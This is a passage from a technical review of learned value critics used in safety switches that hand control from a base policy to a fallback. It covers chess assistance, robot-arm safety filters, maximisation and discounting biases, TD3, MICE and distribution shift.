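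Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without overrides, $r$ the share of those failures that overrides turn into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that overrides turn into failures. Then

$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12 percent and $d$ about 56 percent, so overrides could help only an agent that failed more than 82 percent of the time. This agent failed 89 percent of the time, and its success rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8 points.

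A better critic would not have helped much. On the multi-step questions, overriding only the runs that were going to fail would have gained just 4 to 8 points, because the agents seldom recovered after an override. This was partly because the fallback was the same agent with a step undone or a warning added, and an independent fallback might have a higher $r$. The formula also averages over a set of tasks, so it can show whether a switch is worth installing, but deciding when to override requires an estimate of the gap in each state.

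### Whose future the value describes

A value depends on which policy acts afterwards, so engineers also have to choose which policy the critic should evaluate. The base policy may stay in control to the end, the fallback may take over after one step, or the switch may remain active and choose between them at each step.

Suppose the delivery robot is ten metres from the road. The risk of a collision is 0.08 if the base policy stays in control throughout, and 0.01 if the fallback takes over either now or after one more step. Overriding now looks worthwhile compared with never overriding, because it lowers the risk by 0.07. But it is no safer than overriding one step later, so the robot can keep moving. At the kerb, one more step under the base policy might raise the risk to 0.06 even if the fallback takes over immediately afterwards, so the fallback should take over before that step.

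The critic that He and colleagues built for their running robot estimates what will happen if the base policy stays in control, which tends to make overrides early. Estimating what will happen under the fallback allows later overrides, but it assumes that the fallback will take over when needed. If the next risk estimate is too low and the switch leaves the base policy in control, the robot crosses with a risk of 0.08 instead of the 0.01 assumed in the decision to wait.

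The value of the switched system accounts for this, since it describes what will happen with the current switch. But this value depends on the switch it is supposed to guide. If engineers lower the threshold, the fallback takes over in more states. The values of those states and the states leading to them change, so a critic trained with the old threshold is out of date.

Training the critic on logs from the switched system can undo the switch's protection. If the fallback always prevented a collision at a dangerous corner, the logs contain no collisions there, and a critic fitted to them estimates a low risk for that corner. A switch that overrides the base policy only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold will then leave the base policy in control at the corner, and collisions happen there again.

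### A chess assistant that allows for later mistakes

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice of future matters. The base policy is a human chess player, and an override is a single move that an assistant plays for them. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs and the obvious source of such moves, evaluates a move assuming that near-perfect play will follow. The player may not find the later moves that make it work.

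Let $V^H$ and $Q^H$ be the value functions of the human's policy, with a return of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. With only one override per game, the human makes every later move by definition. If the assistant plays move $a$ in position $s$, the gain is therefore exactly

$$\Delta^H(s,a) = Q^H(s,a) - V^H(s),$$

the advantage of the move relative to the human's own policy. The best override is the move with the highest $Q^H$, in the position where that move gains the most. Finding this position requires knowing the whole game in advance. In a live game, the assistant has to weigh using its one override now against waiting for a better opportunity, which mathematicians call an optimal stopping problem.

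The solution does not work for several overrides, because $Q^H$ assumes that the human makes all the remaining moves. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if three precise moves follow. For a weak player, the sacrifice might be worth 0.40 and a quiet move 0.55, so an assistant with one override should play the quiet move. If the assistant can also play the three precise moves, the sacrifice is worth nearly 1. The correct value assumes that the human and assistant play the remaining moves together, so it depends on the override rule that the assistant is trying to choose.

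Narayanan and colleagues avoid the circularity with an approximation. They keep using $Q^H$ and override whenever the best available gain exceeds a threshold. They vary this threshold to control how often the assistant acts. If overrides are rare, most later moves are still the human's, and $Q^H$ is nearly right.

To estimate these values, they trained an existing chess network further on 256 million positions from online games by players rated 400 to 2800. Given a rating, the network predicts the move a player with that rating would make and the expected result. The strategy they call Valuemax is to play the move with the highest predicted result.

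The single-override test used 100,000 positions at each of five ratings, with 64 simulated continuations after each candidate move. Valuemax did better than Stockfish at every rating. Its lead in win rate was over 2 percent for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 percent at 2400, where the human's later moves are closer to the ones Stockfish assumes.

They then simulated whole games with repeated overrides. For players rated 800, Valuemax did better than Stockfish when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, the limit was about 5 percent. Above these limits, Stockfish did better. More frequent overrides make the play after each one stronger, which makes Stockfish's assumption about that play more accurate.

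The simulations are biased towards Valuemax because the same network supplies the values and plays the human's later moves. Narayanan and colleagues therefore also recruited 20 players, who played 600 games. Each game began just after a move chosen by Valuemax, Stockfish or the human baseline, so the study tested the effect of an override, not whether players take advice. Among players rated below 2000, Valuemax led to significantly better results than either alternative, with differences of more than 35 percent at the lowest level. Among the strongest players, it did no better than Stockfish.

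The study used only positions where the network predicted that Valuemax would lead by at least 20 percent, because typical differences are too small to detect in 600 games. The measured differences therefore do not show the average benefit in ordinary games. This selection also favours positions where the network overstates the lead, which may be why the predicted lead disappeared among the strongest players.

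### Why a good score can hide poor choices

A critic has to compare different actions in the same state to compute a gap. The most common test of a critic, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), instead compares cases drawn at random from the test data, whatever their states. It is the probability that the critic gives a random unsafe case a higher risk than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues used had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it ordered 94 percent of such pairs correctly.

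In a large dataset, the two cases in a pair almost always come from different situations. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, make this explicit for agents that attempt the same tasks repeatedly. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent on the same task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

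In their data, $w$ was below 0.0007. If we round $w$ up to 0.001 and assume a cross-situation score of 0.86, a critic that scores 0.55 within situations, barely better than chance, has a pooled score of 0.8597. A perfect within-situation score of 1 would raise the pooled score only to 0.8601.

A predictor that used only the agent's failure rate on the same task in other runs reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5 because it gave every run of a task the same risk. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under fixed computing budgets to test when stopping a run early and using the budget for other tasks was worthwhile. In the main setting, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 for this, but the early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

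Training has the same imbalance as testing, because a critic learns by reducing its average error over all states, and most of the variation in its targets may lie between states rather than between actions in the same state. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the Atari game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, but the best and second-best actions differed by only about 0.04. An error of 0.3 percent in one of the two action values is enough to reverse their order, yet correcting that error would hardly change the critic's average error.

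In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in language models learning to solve mathematics problems. Their critic explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in returns, which normally indicates good training. But when they gave it five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training.

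### Recognising danger without finding the safe action

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured both abilities in critics meant to keep a robot arm safe. The base policies are vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They choose movements partly at random, so a system can sample several and execute one it predicts to be safe.

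At each decision, Bolla samples 16 candidates, each a half-second sequence of ten actions. The robot executes the first five actions of one candidate before deciding again. The first candidate, called nominal, is the one the policy would have executed on its own. An episode counts as unsafe if the robot pushes a bystander object more than 5 mm, exerts more than 200 newtons, collides with itself or tilts a carried object too far. On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 88.0 percent of episodes, but only 70.5 percent were free of violations.

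Bolla first measured how well a filter could work with perfect prediction. The filter copies the simulator's exact state and runs the nominal candidate in the copy. If that candidate causes no violations, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the filter simulates the other 15 candidates and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also simulates two fallback motions, lifting the gripper straight up or lifting it away from the nearest bystander object, and uses one if it would cause fewer violations than the best candidate.

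This filter made all three policies safer on every benchmark Bolla ran them on. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and a harder variant of it, and by 30.8 points on three kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-10, it rose from 70.5 to 94.0 percent, but task success fell from 88.0 to 83.0 percent.

Bolla then trained six critics to predict whether a candidate would cause a violation, using simulator labels for all 16 candidates at 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the candidate as input, along with images, object positions or the policy's internal features. The sixth received only the state, so it could not distinguish between candidates.

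On new object layouts, the five critics given the candidate action had pooled AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864. The state-only critic also scored 0.864. The pooled score therefore measured how well the critics identified dangerous states, and access to the action did not improve it.

Bolla tested the choice between actions on contested decisions, which have both safe and unsafe candidates, by computing the AUROC over the 16 candidates at each decision. The five critics averaged 0.551 to 0.560, barely above chance, and training one of them specifically to rank candidates did not help. At the 104 contested test decisions where the nominal candidate was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe one 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a random pick. This improvement closes a little over a quarter of the gap between random and perfect choice.

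Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. A learned model of how objects move had a within-decision AUROC of 0.571, and a model that predicts future image features scored below 0.5. Cosmos Policy, a video model adapted to control robots, predicted the positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, worse than the 5.8 mm from assuming that nothing moves. Its network also has a value head, which serves as a critic. Selecting candidates by this value changed the share of safe episodes by −1.0 point (95 percent interval −4.5 to 2.0). This rules out a gain close to the exact simulator's, but not a small one.

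### Small errors in the state

Even with an exact simulator, errors of a few millimeters in object positions can keep the filter from picking a safe alternative. Bolla randomly shifted the object positions given to the filter and tested it on saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, another set of manipulation tasks. With a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still detected unsafe nominal candidates with an AUROC of 0.95, but it picked a safe alternative only 61 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. Chance was 28 percent.

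When the filter controlled the robot, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70 percent of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34 percent on LIBERO-10. Part of the loss came from the check itself, because a wrong position can make an object appear to have already moved more than 5 mm, and the filter then can't register a new violation.

The median error was also a poor predictor of the damage. A network that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm for bystander objects, but its error exceeded 3.4 mm in a tenth of cases, and it located the objects the robot was handling much less precisely. Using its estimates preserved 6.5 points less of the safety gain than adding random errors with a similar median. A few large errors, or errors on the object in the gripper, can therefore matter more than typical accuracy.

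### Most of the gain comes from the fallbacks

The policy's own candidates do not always include a safe one. Bolla found no safe candidate, even among 64 samples, at 43 percent of the decisions on LIBERO-Spatial where the nominal candidate was unsafe. To measure what each half of the filter contributes, Bolla ran $\pi_{0.5}$ with each half alone. One version ranked the 16 candidates but had no fallback motions. The other tried the two fallbacks whenever the nominal candidate was unsafe, without ranking the candidates. Both still used the exact simulator.

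| Version of the filter | Gain in safe episodes, LIBERO-Spatial | Gain in safe episodes, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallbacks | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Fallbacks only | about 10.7 points | about 20.0 points |
| Ranking only | about 5.7 points | about 14.0 points |

The fallbacks alone achieved most of the full filter's gain, and the remaining gap was within the statistical uncertainty on both sets of tasks. Task success on LIBERO-10 fell slightly more with the fallbacks alone, by 7.0 points instead of 5.0.

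This is encouraging for an override switch, because most of the benefit required only comparing the base policy's action with one or two fallbacks, which is the gap defined above. The critics failed at a different comparison. They learned from 16 samples of a single policy, and such samples often differ only slightly. Lifting the gripper is a very different movement, so comparing it with the policy's action might be easier for a critic, but Bolla's ranking results do not test this.

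The exact filter is currently too slow to use. The robot executes its five actions in 0.25 seconds, but on a machine with eight virtual processors, the filter took an average of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to decide when the nominal candidate was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it was not. The filter also needs a simulator whose state it can restore exactly. Exact restoration failed on two other benchmarks, and a physical robot has no such simulator of its surroundings.

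### How general the ranking failure is

The critics had few examples from which to learn the distinction they failed to make. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6 percent) were contested, and all came from one policy. Bolla later retrained critics on growing shares of the contested decisions. Their ranking improved slightly, but the rate at which they picked a safe candidate did not change detectably. Giving the contested decisions more weight made no measurable difference. More varied contested decisions might help, but these experiments do not show how many a critic would need.

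*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a related idea. Its critic also chooses between samples from a vision-language-action policy, but its training gives more weight to states where those samples differ strongly, such as the moment before a grasp. On a physical robot arm, the policy alone succeeded in 58.3 percent of episodes. Adding a critic trained with equal weight on all states raised this to 65.6 percent, and the reweighted critic raised it to 71.9 percent. With 96 episodes per method, reweighting added only six successes, but the three methods ranked in the same order on simulated kitchen tasks. These figures measure completed tasks, not safety violations, so they do not contradict Bolla, but they do show that a learned critic can choose usefully among one policy's samples.

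A critic can be useful even when its average ranking accuracy is close to chance. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based game. At each step they sampled four actions, tried each one in a copy of the game and used the critic to score the resulting state. Executing the action with the highest score gave a success rate of 70.4 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for a majority vote among the samples. Yet the critic correctly ordered only 57 percent of pairs of actions from the same state.

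In most of those pairs, the two actions hardly differed in value, and the critic's mistakes were concentrated where choosing the wrong action made little difference. The critic was right 53 percent of the time in the half of the pairs with the smaller estimated gaps and 71 percent of the time in the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action led to success in all three test continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of them correctly.

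This explanation fits Bolla's critics less well. A contested decision always includes some candidates that cause a violation and some that do not, so the choice does affect the outcome. Some of these differences may still be slight, since a push of 4.9 mm counts as safe and one of 5.1 mm as unsafe. AUROC treats mistakes over slight and large differences alike, so it does not show how many of the critics' errors were harmless.

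## Biases that training builds into value estimates

A critic can mostly overestimate or mostly underestimate values, even in states that appeared thousands of times in training. Such a bias harms a switch more than scattered errors of the same size, because it shifts the estimates in many states together, towards or away from the threshold. One common bias comes from taking the largest of several noisy estimates, and another comes from discounting.

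### Why the largest of several noisy estimates is too high

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions in some state, all with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Although each estimate is right on average, the largest of the ten tends to be too high. It falls below 0 only if all ten errors are negative, which happens once in $2^{10} = 1024$ cases.

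Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a single estimate is below $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ its density. All ten are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^{10}$. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest estimate, whose mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\right] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54.$$

With two actions the excess is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51. This is maximisation bias.

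Q-learning, the classic method for learning the values of the best policy, uses this maximum in its training target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$. The excess of 1.54 therefore raises the estimate for the earlier state by $\gamma \times 1.54$, and further training spreads the error to the states before it. If errors of this size persisted in every state, the bias $b$ in each action value would satisfy $b = \gamma(b + 1.54)$, which gives about 29 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

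Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced unexplained failures of neural networks in reinforcement learning to the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of noisy value estimates. They assumed errors uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and proved that with $n$ equally good actions the maximum is too high by $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. This is the worst case, and the bias disappears if the best action's true value exceeds all others by more than $2\varepsilon$. They therefore expected more overestimation in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games, where few moves are.

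Small errors can spoil learning. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a goal worth 1 that lies 60 steps away, with five actions at each step, Q-learning should be expected to fail unless the error bound $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0094. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One type of network often produced values too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

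### Separating the choice from its value

Van Hasselt (2010) tested Q-learning on roulette in *Double Q-learning*. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or leave the table with $0. After 100,000 rounds in which Q-learning updated every action, it valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different learning-rate schedule lowered these estimates to about $9.60.

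Walking away is the fallback here. It ends the game, so its value doesn't depend on an estimate of the next state and stays correct at $0. The bias raised the estimated values of all the bets by similar amounts, so a switch that compared betting with walking away would never override the gambler. Comparing one bet with another would still give nearly the right answer.

Van Hasselt's remedy is to learn two value functions from separate experience. One selects the best next action, and the other estimates that action's value for the target. An overestimate in the first function can still determine which action is selected, but the inflated value no longer enters the target.

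Choosing an action with one value function and estimating its value with a second removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and every estimate has a unit-variance error. With one function, the larger of the two estimates averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. With two functions, the first picks the worse action 24 percent of the time, so the second function's estimate for the chosen action averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low. Van Hasselt proves that the average two-function estimate never exceeds the true maximum, and that it falls short whenever the first function sometimes picks a worse action.

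An agent that performs well may still have value estimates that are too inaccurate to compare with a threshold. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36.

### Taking the lower of two critics

Methods for robot control usually train a policy network, the actor, to choose actions to which the critic, the learned value function, assigns high values. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that overestimation also occurs without an explicit maximum over actions, because training moves the actor towards actions whose values the critic overestimates. On two simulated tasks, walking and hopping, the average value estimate of DDPG, a leading method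 of the time, over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes.

A pair of actors and critics in the style of double Q-learning reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The two critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so their errors were not independent. Fujimoto and colleagues' own method, TD3, trains two critics and puts the lower estimate into the target:

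$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} \hat Q_i(s',a').$$

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates is meant to cancel overestimation, but the size of the correction depends on how much the critics disagree, which may not match the size of the bias. For a fixed action, if the critics' errors are independent with unit variance, the lower estimate averages 0.56 below the true value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it averages only 0.18 below.

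Taking the lower of two critics' estimates can still leave values too high, or it can make them too low. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overestimation as a continuing problem in methods that do this. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports underestimation in soft actor-critic, a widely used method of this kind, when the actor network is small. In those cases, replacing the minimum with the mean or even the maximum often improved performance.

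Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that TD3 may underestimate values, but consider this far preferable to overestimation. The actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors do not spread through the policy. This argument applies to training an agent, but not to a rule that overrides the agent whenever its expected return looks too low. Under such a rule, an underestimate can immediately trigger a needless switch to the fallback. Engineers sometimes make a critic pessimistic on purpose, but nobody chose the size of TD3's underestimation, which is a side effect.

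### When the critic predicts cost

For a critic that predicts cost or risk, lower is better, so the same bias makes the estimates too low. The lowest of ten equally good estimates averages 1.54 too low, understating the danger. The TD3 remedy must therefore be changed to take the higher of two risk estimates, because taking the lower would make the underestimate worse.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why estimation error matters more for cost than for reward. A reward critic can be very wrong and still lead to the right action if it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic also has to estimate the size of the cost accurately, because the system compares its estimate with a limit.

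How maximisation bias affects a switch depends on what the rule compares:

| The rule overrides when | Effect of the bias | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return is too low | Return looks too high | Missed override |
| Risk estimate is too high | Risk looks too low | Missed override |
| Safety margin is too low | Margin looks too wide | Missed override |
| The gap between the fallback's value and the proposed action's is too large, and the fallback learned from the same critic | Fallback looks too good, so the gap looks too large | Needless override |

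The reachability target limits overestimation because it never exceeds the present distance to failure. A robot half a metre from the road gets a target of at most 0.5, however noisy the critic is. But if its true margin is −1, a target of 0.5 still leads to a missed override.

The bias arises when a policy learns to exploit a particular critic's errors. Engineers can avoid most of it by freezing the policy and then fitting a new critic to its behaviour, as He and colleagues did for their running robot and Xue and colleagues did for their driving teachers. *Recovery RL* (2020), by contrast, keeps updating the critic while the fallback trains against it. On an object-extraction task, a fallback trained this way did much worse than one that planned its recovery with a learned dynamics model. The paper suggests that planning compensates better for the critic's errors. In most tasks, however,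 the fallback was already in control when a violation occurred, so missed overrides cannot explain most of the failures there.

### MICE: measuring and correcting underestimated cost

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured how far cost critics' estimates are from the true costs. Their agents have no fallback and learn to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. When the cost exceeds the limit, training shifts to reducing the critic's cost estimate, which moves the policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

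Gao and colleagues found that critics trained with two established algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several environments. CPO limits how far each update may change the policy. PID Lagrangian raises a penalty on cost when the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowers it when the agent meets the limit. For a range of states, they compared the critic's estimate with the true cost, which they computed by averaging the discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy.

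Minimisation may not be the only cause of underestimates. Gao and colleagues note in an appendix that a critic's random starting values are likely to be too low in high-cost regions. The estimates there would stay too low until enough updates had raised them, even if the policy never exploited an error.

Their method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), adds an extra cost near places where the agent has already got into trouble. It works as follows:

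1. The system stores the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states. A stored state at distance $l$ contributes $\xi/(l^2+\xi)$, with $\xi = 0.001$, and the extra cost $c^I$ is the square root of the sum.
3. The critic's target becomes $c^E + \beta c^I + \gamma \hat Q_C(s',a')$, where $c^E$ is the actual cost of the step.
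4. The system compares the critic's estimates with the costs that followed in recent runs. It raises the weight $\beta$ if the estimates were too low and lowers it if they were too high.

The extra cost falls quickly as the distance between the current state and the stored states grows. If ten stored states match the current one exactly, $c^I$ is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ before rescaling. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, it is about 0.95. The weight $\beta$ also contains a factor that shrinks with every update, so the extra cost fades out and, under idealised conditions, the critic converges to the true values.

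Gao and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks with hazards or boundaries and on four simulated robots with a speed limit, using six random seeds and ten million steps per run. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less than the baselines and earned similar or higher reward. On the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training, matching Saute and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, and earned more reward than either. The bias in its cost estimates came close to zero.

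Gao and colleagues also tried the reversed TD3 remedy, using the higher of two cost critics' estimates, on two of the navigation tasks. It reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute this to the remaining correlation between the networks.

These results do not fully establish that the agents were safer because the bias was corrected. The extra cost also counts towards the limit during training, which has the same effect as setting a stricter limit. In an experiment that partly addresses this, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant addition of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and an addition of 5 led to more violations than an addition of 3, so evidently it mattered where the extra cost applied as well as how large it was. MICE also has to observe unsafe states before it can store them, although Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing logs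 where such experience is impractical to collect. The agents had no fallback, so the study measures violations during learning. In a switch that overrides the agent when estimated risk exceeds a limit, the same underestimation would cause missed overrides.

### Discounting makes distant failures look unlikely

Discounting makes a risk estimate too low even if the critic learns its target perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a failure that is certain to happen in 50 steps has a value of $0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$. With a switching threshold of 0.10, the base policy therefore stays in control until the failure is 44 steps away.

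*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) also treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that a run ends at each step. Under this interpretation, 92 percent of the runs in the example end before the failure would occur, but the real robot keeps running until it fails.

Whether the delay causes a missed override depends on how much time the fallback needs. If it can stop the robot within 20 steps, a warning at 44 steps is early enough. If it needs 60, the override comes too late. For a failure of probability $p$ that lies $n$ steps away to reach the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the discount factor must satisfy

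$$p\,\gamma^n \ge \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}.$$

For the discounted estimate to reach a threshold of 0.10 when a failure is 60 steps away, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.963 if the failure is certain and at least 0.989 if its probability is 0.2. The discount factor and the threshold therefore have to be chosen together, and *Recovery RL* tuned both for each task.

A rule based on the value gap misses distant losses in the same way. If an action makes a crash in 50 steps unavoidable and the crash carries a penalty of 10, the action adds only 0.77 to the gap at $\gamma = 0.95$. A switch with a threshold of 1 would not override the action.

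Discounting causes the opposite error if the critic predicts success, as the one for He and colleagues' running robot does. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that rewards the system for safely reaching a known safe region, discounted by the time it takes. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a run that is certain to arrive safely in 50 steps has a value of only 0.077, so a rule that overrides the policy when this value is low would interrupt it.

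Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 makes maximisation bias worse, so it is not always a good solution. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the accumulated bias in the formula above is 19 times the error from a single maximum, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 99 times. An estimate of expected return can grow this much, but a risk estimate has to stay between 0 and 1. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) suggests, as a compromise, learning with the discounted risk but comparing the undiscounted risk with the limit.

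*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the discount from the target for safety margins. With the usual one-step target, each update carries information about a distant fall back by only one step. The paper's target instead takes the worst safety reading over a random number of future steps, averaging 100 in the main setting. It includes the critic's estimate at the end of this stretch only some of the time, and less often for longer stretches. This keeps learning stable without discounting, and the value approaches the true margin as the average stretch grows.

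This critic estimated margins and the boundary of the safe region more accurately than a discounted one-step critic for humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid collisions. Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would stay safe, so their reference values may leave out later failures.

### Picking the controller with the higher estimate

Even when critics are unbiased, a switch that picks the highest of their estimates gets one that is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. With three equally good options and unit-variance errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move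 apart. According to a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, it is 0.54 when the values are one standard deviation apart, and the best option is then chosen 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

Choosing the controller with the lowest estimated cost favours controllers whose costs are underestimated. The arithmetic is the same as for maximisation bias, but the error occurs when the system acts and does not feed back into training. Ferreira and Krogh's water-tank switch is exposed to this bias because it chose controllers this way. With two equally good controllers and independent normal errors of unit variance, the chosen controller's cost is underestimated by 0.56 on average.

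If one controller is actually better by one standard deviation, the switch picks the wrong one 24 percent of the time. The error is a missed override if the fallback was better and a needless override if the base policy was better. If the base policy is better in most states, most errors will therefore be needless overrides.

The number of candidates on each side can bias the comparison much further. Suppose the switch compares one action from the base policy with ten fallback actions, all equally good. A fallback action has the highest estimate in 10 of 11 cases, so the switch overrides 91 percent of the time for no benefit. If the base policy instead proposes ten equally good actions against a single fallback that is one standard deviation better, the fallback has the highest estimate only about 32 percent of the time, so the switch fails to make most of the useful overrides.

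Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards a typical value and move noisier estimates further. In an invented example, the values of both controllers average 5 across states, with a standard deviation of 1. The base policy's estimate is 6.0 with an error of 0.2, and the fallback's is 6.5 with an error of 1, because the fallback has rarely acted. The standard formula for Gaussian errors changes the first to 5.96 and the second to 5.75, so the base policy keeps control. If both estimates were equally noisy, the correction would shrink the gap between them but not change their order, so it would affect only a rule that requires the gap to exceed a threshold.

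## States the value function has not seen

Maximisation bias and discounting distort a critic's estimates even in states covered by its training data. In states outside that coverage, the data do not determine the estimate at all. The network still outputs a number, and it is impossible to tell from the number alone that the data do not support it.

Distribution shift can occur in a switched system when the dynamics or sensors change after training, when the base policy changes, when switching leads the system into states that neither policy would reach alone, or when an opponent or an optimiser inside the system seeks out the critic's errors. These causes need different remedies. Engineers who expect rain can add wet roads to the training data, but an adaptive opponent will look for situations that the new data still omit.

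### Changed dynamics and sensors

Suppose the delivery robot is 2 metres from the road on a wet pavement, where it needs 3 metres to stop instead of the usual 1.5. The true safety margin is −1 metre, but a critic trained only on dry pavements still estimates 0.5. The robot's position and speed are ordinary, so an alarm for unusual states would not go off either.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) tested a critic under such changes on a simulated four-legged robot. The critic estimates the probability that the robot will stay on its feet for a short period. They trained it on flat ground, then tested it with random pushes on flat and uneven ground. The critic rated 8.0 percent of failing episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6 percent on uneven ground. These rates are hard to reconcile with the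 overall accuracy of about 60 percent that the paper also reports, so the increase is more informative than either rate.

Ju and colleagues' system slightly adjusts the base policy's action instead of handing control to a fallback, so it has to predict how each action would change the value estimate. They compared two ways to do this. The first combines a state-only critic, which rates states, with a physics simulator on standard settings, which predicts the state an action will lead to. The second uses a state-action critic, which takes the action as an input and learns its effect from the transitions that followed in training, under randomised physics.

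On uneven ground with strong pushes, the simulator's predictions were wrong. In one run, the critic's estimate fell to about 0.5 for the predicted next state but stayed close to 1 for the state the robot actually reached. The system then corrected actions that needed no correction. Because the same critic produced both estimates, the error came from the simulator. If the simulator erred in the opposite direction, the system would miss an imminent fall.

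Across five training runs, the state-action critic led to higher success rates under pushes than the state-only critic. When Ju and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions, the state-action critic did slightly better if the noise was rare, but the state-only critic did better if it was frequent. They attribute this to the state-action critic taking the action as an input, which makes it more sensitive to large and frequent disturbances of that action. Engineers would therefore need to know which kind of disturbance to expect before choosing between the two.

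A prediction horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best under stronger pushes. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions, which led to more corrections and lower returns.

The filter in *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) simulates a fixed stopping manoeuvre among the obstacles the robot currently measures, instead of using a learned value. This handles new layouts well, but if the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the simulation could be as wrong as a learned value function's estimate.

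### Correcting the value when the world model is wrong

A robot that works from camera images has no list of positions and speeds to give the critic. So researchers often train a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. They then train the safety critic on imagined runs inside the world model. If the world model predicts that a dangerous action will end well, the critic learns to rate that action as safe.

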